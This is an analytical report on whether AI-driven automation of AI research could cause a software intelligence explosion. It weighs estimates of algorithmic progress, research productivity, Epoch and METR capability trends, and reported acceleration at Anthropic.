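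Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked the same question about AI software. The doubling times they collected for training efficiency ranged from 25 days for the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition. They gave most weight to language models. One analysis found that training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, but it left out gains from fine-tuning and other work after pretraining. Another found that the cost of running models of equal performance had halved every 3.6 months, but part of that saving came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for the efficiency of both training and running models.

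A doubling every six months is a fourfold gain each year, so the ratio is above 1 if research effort grew less than fourfold a year. They measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software probably improves faster than effort grows.

That measure leaves out computation for experiments, which has also grown quickly. Suppose the number of researchers doubles each year, experimental computation grows 3.3-fold, and each accounts for half of spending. Adding computation to the measure then lowers the estimated return from 2 to about 1.5. But Eth and Davidson measured only efficiency, and they think new capabilities may have contributed even more to software progress. Including those would raise the return.

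The AI fields with published doubling times may be unusually successful. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of algorithms in general in which close to half of the algorithm families showed almost no improvement over several decades.

Davidson and Houlden write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that their simulation and Eth and Davidson's report both rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates. The two therefore should not count as independent evidence. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their ranges again fell on both sides of 1. They warned that the data on effort and results are very imperfect.

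### The calibration of September 2026

People still do much of the research, so a return above 1 is not yet enough for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried to calibrate the whole loop as it works today. The loop's strength is the product of the three terms in their condition, and it has to exceed 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency.

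They set the return to research at 1. They took efficiency to be growing threefold a year, a figure from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study of pretraining by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. To estimate the growth of research effort, they averaged the growth rates of its inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. They chose these weights because, in a laboratory that minimises its costs, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. If an input takes 30 per cent of the budget, for example, increasing it by 1 per cent raises research effort by 0.3 per cent. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold, so they used threefold for research effort as well.

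The last of the three terms is the best measured. If capability is defined as e^ECI, the exponential of Epoch's index, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent. This estimate comes from comparing models, among which a tenfold increase in training computation goes with about 15 more points on the index. The estimate assumes that a tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect.

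They had almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they worked out how large it would have to be for the product to exceed 1. It would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching its researchers to the newer model made their research 15 per cent more productive.

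To see how far reality was from this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point.

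Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold. The fourfold figure comes from the system card for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the endpoints do not quite match. If that model scores several points above or below Opus 4.8 on the index, the 9 per cent changes.

### What this would mean for the growth curve

With these numbers, the strength of the loop is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. The following arithmetic only illustrates what this value would imply if it stayed constant.

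Suppose that all outside inputs (the number of researchers, their chips, and the computation for training) stay fixed. With a return to research of 1, β equals λ, so the growing difficulty of research subtracts λ from the returns exponent. The feedback through capability adds back 0.59λ. This gives p = 1 − 0.41λ, so efficiency grows as a polynomial of degree about 2.4 if λ is 1 and about 4.8 if λ is 0.5.

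The table assumes that efficiency is tripling every year at the moment of the freeze and shows how many times higher it is later.

| Strength of the loop | λ = 1, after 5 years | λ = 1, after 10 years | λ = 0.5, after 5 years | λ = 0.5, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 6.5 | 12 | 14 | 42 |
| 0.59 | 17 | 62 | 39 | 306 |
| 1 | 243 | 59,049 | 243 | 59,049 |

Feedback of this strength multiplies the ten-year gain by five to seven, but the gain is still far below what exponential growth would give. The value of λ matters about as much as the feedback. The calibration does not provide this value, because dividing growth rates gives only the ratio of λ to β.

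In reality the outside inputs are growing. If they keep growing at a constant rate while training computation stays fixed, a loop strength of 0.59 eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4. A threefold annual gain would become a gain of about fourteenfold.

### How disputed rates of progress change the result

The first term depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and estimates of this differ widely. The table uses the rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. It keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year and the productivity gain at 9 per cent per point.

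| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it measures | Gain per index point needed | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining, small scale | 42% | 0.22 |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining, frontier scale | 18% | 0.49 |
| 3-fold | pretraining | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5-fold | all of AI software | 13% | 0.67 |
| 10-fold | all of AI software | 7% | 1.2 |

The last row reverses the conclusion. With λ = 1 and everything else unchanged, it gives singular growth that reaches infinity in about four years. The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's February 2026 estimate for Epoch AI. If it covers a more recent period than the threefold figure, research effort may also have been growing faster then, which would make the return lower than the table's value.

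The first two rows come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which found that new algorithms save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. This finding also weakens the third term. If efficiency gains depend on ever larger training runs, researchers with a fixed amount of computation could expect smaller gains from better algorithms, and 6.5 would be too high.

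Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a small scale, as university groups already do.

It is also unclear how much of the measured gain comes from research. Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic progress is progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining data seems to be a one-time gain. Data for later training may be easier to keep improving, and AI could help produce it.

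### Research effort and spending on AI labour

The calibration leaves out growth in the computation used to run AI systems that do research, because no laboratory has published how much it uses for this. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run models for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

The share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it was at most 1 per cent at the start of those six months. The announcement doesn't include the actual levels, so the share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. If coding inference averaged 5 per cent of all research spending over the period, it would raise the annual growth of research effort from threefold to about 4.5-fold. Dividing the old rate of algorithmic progress by this new growth rate would lower the estimated return from 1 to 0.73. But growth would no longer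 be steady, so the ratio would not be a valid estimate. The original estimate uses threefold growth partly because its figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before this surge.

Using newer data would create another problem, because the formula for research effort counts the computation that runs AI researchers but not improvements in the AI itself. This omission hardly mattered when AI did little research. Once better models raise research effort substantially, the formula will understate the growth in effort and so overstate the return on it.

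### Evidence on researcher productivity

The middle term rests on people's reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 index points, those gains would give a loop strength of only 0.14 to 0.28. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If research output had grown by the same factor, the strength would be about 0.84, which is still below the threshold. Lines of code surely overstate the gain, because AI can write long programs that add little to research.

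Research effort also rises less than staff productivity does, because research needs computation as well as labour. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is also a third, making staff four times as productive raises research effort by only about 60 per cent, and the strength of the loop falls from 0.59 to about 0.2.

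The most serious objection is that this estimate may be too low, because the 9 per cent is an average over 16 points and the effect per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added about 17 per cent, and the strength of the feedback would now be 1.1. The survey result is therefore compatible with a loop that is already above the threshold.

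Cunningham and colleagues also give a formula that doesn't rely on surveys. If AI labour equals the amount of computation it uses multiplied by capability to the power γ, the middle term is γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI. They derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from older studies of how far extra computation can replace a better model. If γ is 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers for the middle term to reach 0.15. If γ is 0.15, the term would fall just short of that level even if the laboratory spent its whole research budget this way.

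By this formula, a middle term of 9 per cent would require a spending share of 30 to 60 per cent, but the authors think the actual share is still low. Either the survey figure is too high, or the formula misses part of what better models contribute. The mismatch may come from the old studies, which compared models on tasks that had little to do with running a long research project.

Direct tests of AI on research problems give mixed results:

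- Recent models generally outperform people on optimisation problems when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but they solve few complex debugging problems.
- Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on choices that arise during AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time.
- METR had an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. People's contributions cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, with returns that fell much more slowly.

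The NanoGPT result comes from a single run, but it suggests that extra spending on AI labour soon yields little further improvement. An agent that quickly finds all the easy improvements would look very productive in a short test and contribute much less over a year. The strength of the feedback loop depends on whether the next model finds improvements that the last one missed.

In a research note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call their calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. They do not find the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

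### What laboratories could publish

Much of this uncertainty concerns facts that AI companies already know or could find out. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish, among other things:

- the training computation of models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms have improved
- the number of research staff, with researchers separate from engineers, and total research spending adjusted for changes in prices
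- spending on experiments and on running AI for research, over time
- how well AI performs on real problems in training language models, alone and together with people.

Spending records would establish how fast research effort is growing, but not how much a better model adds. One proposal is a randomised trial in which some researchers get a more capable model than others. This would measure the middle term directly, without relying on researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work. Laboratories could also randomly vary how much labour and experimental computation each team receives, although this would be expensive.

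An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both. Answers of 10, 20 and 100 per cent would imply that labour and computation are strong complements, and that a growing AI workforce would soon be short of chips. Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether the two are complements with company data. Managers' answers would still be opinions, and no manager has run a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers as today's.

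### Local measurements and later explosions

Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that returns over a limited range can't confirm or exclude a singularity. This objection also applies to the feedback loop, because even a perfect measurement of it would cover only the levels of capability that AI has already passed through. Ord adds that outcomes near the threshold are extremely sensitive to small differences, while measurements of AI are rough.

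Two versions of the frozen-input case with λ = 1 show how far a local value can be trusted. Both start with a loop strength of 0.59 and efficiency tripling each year. In one, the strength stays constant. In the other, it rises by 0.1 each time efficiency triples, because better models take over more of the research.

| Years after the freeze | Efficiency, constant strength | Efficiency, rising strength |
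|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 25 |
| 18 | about 210 | infinite |

After five years, the two levels are close enough that noise in the data could hide the difference. After about 18 years, one process has reached a singularity while the other is still growing polynomially. In both cases, the initial measurement was correct, as was its implication that growth would slow down at first.

Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change and do not claim that their condition holds at every level. They point out that even a temporary acceleration would be notable. The local value may be the most useful number available for planning the next few years, even if it changes at levels that AI has not reached.

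For the longer run, Ord recommends also examining how the elasticity has been changing and how far generation times can shrink. In the second version of the example, the feedback strength rises by about half within five years, from 0.59 to 0.88, while efficiency is still less than 1.5 times its level in the first version. Repeated estimates of the feedback strength could therefore distinguish the two versions before the growth curve could, but only if the estimates became far more precise. Present estimates range from 0.2 to 1.2, depending on whose figure for the rate of algorithmic progress is used.

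## What observed AI progress can and cannot show about the curve

Forecasters can also look for the curve in the record of AI capability, without examining the parts of the loop. Most who do this use Epoch's index or METR's time horizon.

### The two main series

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch has since estimated the rise at 14 or 15 points a year, and between GPT-5 and Astra it was about 16 points a year. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth in e^ECI, so the series looks like exponential growth whose rate increased once.

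METR's 50 per cent time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. METR originally reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, the estimate varied with the starting year, from 196 days using data since 2019 to 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are near four months. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months. A seven-month doubling time means 3.3-fold growth a year, a four-month one means 8-fold, and an 89-day one means 17-fold.

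METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, and it calls measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Horizon estimates have therefore become least precise in the period when an upward bend in the curve would matter most.

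### Why growing inputs hide the exponent

Both series cover periods when inputs were growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff and experimental computation have also grown quickly.

Those inputs are enough to explain the slope of Epoch's index. In their calibration, multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.72) goes with 6.5 more points. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the expected slope is

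6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 6.5 × 2.60, or about 17 points a year.

Computation contributes about 10 of these points and algorithms about 7. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that the computation needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. With that figure, the slope is about 16. Steady growth in the inputs would therefore produce roughly what Epoch observes, even if the feedback did not strengthen.

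This is only a consistency check, because the 6.5 comes from fitting the index to the computation used by past models. Newer models tend to use more computation and better algorithms, so part of the fitted effect of computation may come from better algorithms.

Steady growth with rising inputs suggests that the returns exponent p was below 1 over the period, since growth would otherwise have kept accelerating. It doesn't show how far below 1 p was, because very different values of p can produce the same steady growth, as in the slow-depletion and fast-depletion fields.

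### Three explanations for a faster trend

METR's three figures are evidence against a single exponential, which would have a constant doubling time. They are consistent with at least three other explanations.

*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post on the revision, predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of spending on computation. Developers can expand a new kind of training much faster than the total budget only while it is a small part of that budget.

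A trend can also steepen because its composition changes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, then 4.9-, 6.4- and 8.0-fold. Neither company's growth rate has changed, and the total can never grow more than tenfold a year. The trend in the best AI system's performance steepens in a similar way when a method that started behind but improves faster takes the lead.

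In continuous super-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The table compares a horizon that doubles every four months with one that takes 4.5 months to double at first, then 10 per cent less time for each doubling than for the one before.

| Months | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 7.7 |
| 18 | 23 | 29 |
| 24 | 64 | 150 |
| 36 | 512 | about 40,000 |
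| 45 | about 2,400 | infinite |

After a year the curves are 4 per cent apart, and after 18 months about 27 per cent. METR's margins of error for recent models are wider than either gap. A forecaster would need about two years of good data to distinguish the curves, but measurements of the horizon are unreliable above 16 hours.

The faster trend may partly reflect a change in what the series measures. In its revision, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks may matter more, because the best models crossed most of that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the faster trend first appeared.

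This can't be the whole explanation, though. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, and that whole range is above the flat stretch. It therefore doubled every 3.7 months, or every 4.3 months if the later value is 20 per cent too high. Epoch's index also steepened in 2024, so progress probably did speed up, but neither series shows that it has kept speeding up since.

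### The AI 2027 curve

The best-known super-exponential forecast of the time horizon accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In one version of their timeline model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.15. The shrinking column in the table above follows this pattern.

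They gave two main arguments for this shape. An AI that can complete a one-month task probably needs few new skills to complete a two-month one, so later doublings should be easier. And an AI that could handle a task of any length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by titotal, argues that the forecast gives little justification for this curve and that the curve fits METR's past data poorly. It also objects that the curve's shape largely determines the forecast. The arithmetic supports this last objection. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at an hour or at a second, so evidence about how capable today's systems are does not change that date.

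The authors accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but still considered super-exponential growth likely. In December 2025 they published a new model that relates the horizon to effective compute and represents the automation of coding and research separately. It put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mostly because they now expected partial automation to speed up progress less.

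A curve over time combines the growth of effective compute with the amount of additional compute needed to double the horizon. The new structure is an improvement because it separates them. If each doubling needs less additional effective compute than the one before, the horizon can grow super-exponentially while effective compute grows at a constant rate. Such a curve would be evidence about the difficulty of long tasks, not about self-improvement. In his critique, titotal was therefore right that the fit could support little, but it doesn't follow that growth will be exponential.

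### Acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more direct claims about AI's effect on research. In its August 2026 risk report, summarised by Benzinga (2026), it wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast. It had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

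That month Anthropic also introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads from start to finish under supervision. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, the share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The share doesn't measure the speed of research, so its rapid rise doesn't show explosive growth. By Amdahl's law, research would be only 1.35 times as fast even if the tasks that Claude leads took no time. The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up tasks it works on with people.

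METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, after an 11-week investigation inside the company. Its central estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes this estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, although Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

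Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both could make the acceleration look too large. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure.

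### Why a twofold speed-up fits two different futures

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the new trend as 29 points a year. If training computation still contributes about 10 of these, algorithms contribute about 19 instead of 7. A speed-up of less than two in the index would then require algorithmic progress to be about 2.7 times as fast, or nearly 20-fold a year instead of threefold. (This applies the industry-wide figures to one company, so it is only a rough illustration.)

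A single improvement in research tools would probably not sustain that pace. If a new tool suddenly made algorithmic progress 2.7 times as fast, Jones's equation with λ = β = 1 and research effort tripling every year implies that progress would be only 27 per cent faster than the old pace after a year, because the easier improvements would run out sooner. With λ and β both at 0.5, it would be 57 per cent faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports a similar conclusion from METR, that hiring, new data or a breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Research productivity would have had to keep rising, as it would if each new model helped more than the last.

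But feedback that keeps working need not be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Let s be the strength of the loop as Cunningham and colleagues define it, with a return to research of 1. If outside research effort grows at a rate n and training computation at a rate c, the growth rate of efficiency, g, settles at

g = (n + s·c)/(1 − s).

With effort tripling and training computation growing 4.5-fold a year, an s of 0.42 is enough to raise efficiency growth to nearly 20-fold a year. The index would then rise by a steady 29 points a year for as long as the inputs kept growing at these rates. With an s above 1, growth could speed up by the same amount in the first year and then keep accelerating. METR's finding is good evidence that the loop matters, but it doesn't show that s is above 1.

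The chart's details leave the same ambiguity. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump in capability with the release of Mythos, followed by growth at the old pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules this out, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well.

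Successive estimates of the speed-up have risen from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9, and thezvi treats the higher figure as further confirmation that progress is accelerating. The estimates could also have risen this way if the slope changed only once and newer models made that change easier to see. All three estimates lie within METR's interval.

### The case for continued acceleration

Many people who follow AI research closely expect the speed-up to continue, and the past year partly supports them. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

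Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its safety policy. The threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI's contribution be a plausible cause. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

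Compounding would work as in Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on ever faster computers. If the pace doubled after two years of progress at the old pace, and each further block of that much progress doubled it again, the second block would take one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many blocks would then fit into the two years after the first doubling. If the pace doubled only once, those two years would contain two blocks. We can't distinguish these cases from one observed doubling of the pace.

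Supporters can also cite evidence about the mechanism. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although Infobae reports that METR changed its view several times and has little confidence in the conclusion. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argues from the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and says that some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

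### Naam's case for a weak loop

The technologist Ramez Naam argued the opposite in September 2026. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he expects very rapid progress but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks AI has raised research productivity without making progress keep accelerating.

His main evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. Without human help, its models succeeded at 86 per cent of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and about the same in July alone. *AI 2027* had forecast that this length would be around 11 hours by then, 44 times as long.

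The factor of 44 is weak evidence about the growth curve, because research at OpenAI and METR's tests involve different tasks. If real work were always 44 times harder in this sense, both horizons would still double at the same rate. The lack of growth over seven months is much better evidence, although researchers may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

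In November, Naam reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October, but far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. He used little data from Anthropic because the company had not published comparable detail. His best evidence and METR's therefore come from different companies, and both could be right.

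Naam's estimate can be roughly compared with METR's if his loop strength means the same thing as s. His estimate would then put s between 0.1 and 0.2, and the formula above would give an eventual speed-up of the index by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.25. METR's overall range for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3. The loop there is therefore probably stronger than Naam thinks, unless something other than AI explains more of the acceleration than METR believes.

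### Observations that would separate the curves

The most informative observation would be growth with inputs held fixed. In the earlier example of a developer that freezes its inputs, with λ = 1, a loop strength of 0.59 would raise the index by 5.9 points in the first year and 10 points over two years. A loop strength of 1.2 would raise it by 8.1 points in the first year and 19 points over two years. Growth would start at about 7 points a year in both cases, then slow in the first and speed up in the second.

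The gap after one year is only about 2 points. By dprkay's reading, some of Anthropic's unreleased models differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public ones that probably came from the same pretraining run. A convincing test might therefore take two years, and no leading developer is likely to hold its computing power constant for that long. A laboratory could run a smaller test by giving each successive model the same research problem, budget and human team. If each new model found larger percentage improvements than the last, even after the easy improvements had been made, the feedback would be outpacing the growing difficulty. Burtsev also wants estimates of both effects over successive development cycles, because fast progress isn't necessarily self-amplifying.

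Generation times would help distinguish very fast growth from a singularity. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. A full generation may take longer than the gaps between these dates, because training runs can overlap and one pretraining run can produce several models.

The remaining quantity is research output per unit of effort, for which the available figures are poor. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates are accurate, the company's research may have sped up much less. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is a third, 12 times as much labour makes research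 only 2.3 times as fast. Repeating the proposed randomised trial with successive models would show whether the feedback is strengthening.

Developers could also publish more of their records. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI has released figures on how its pretraining perplexity, a version of pretraining loss, has improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same. Such figures are hard to interpret alone because training computation has been growing. Combined with the computation and staff behind each model, they could show whether the same effort now produces more progress than it did a year earlier.
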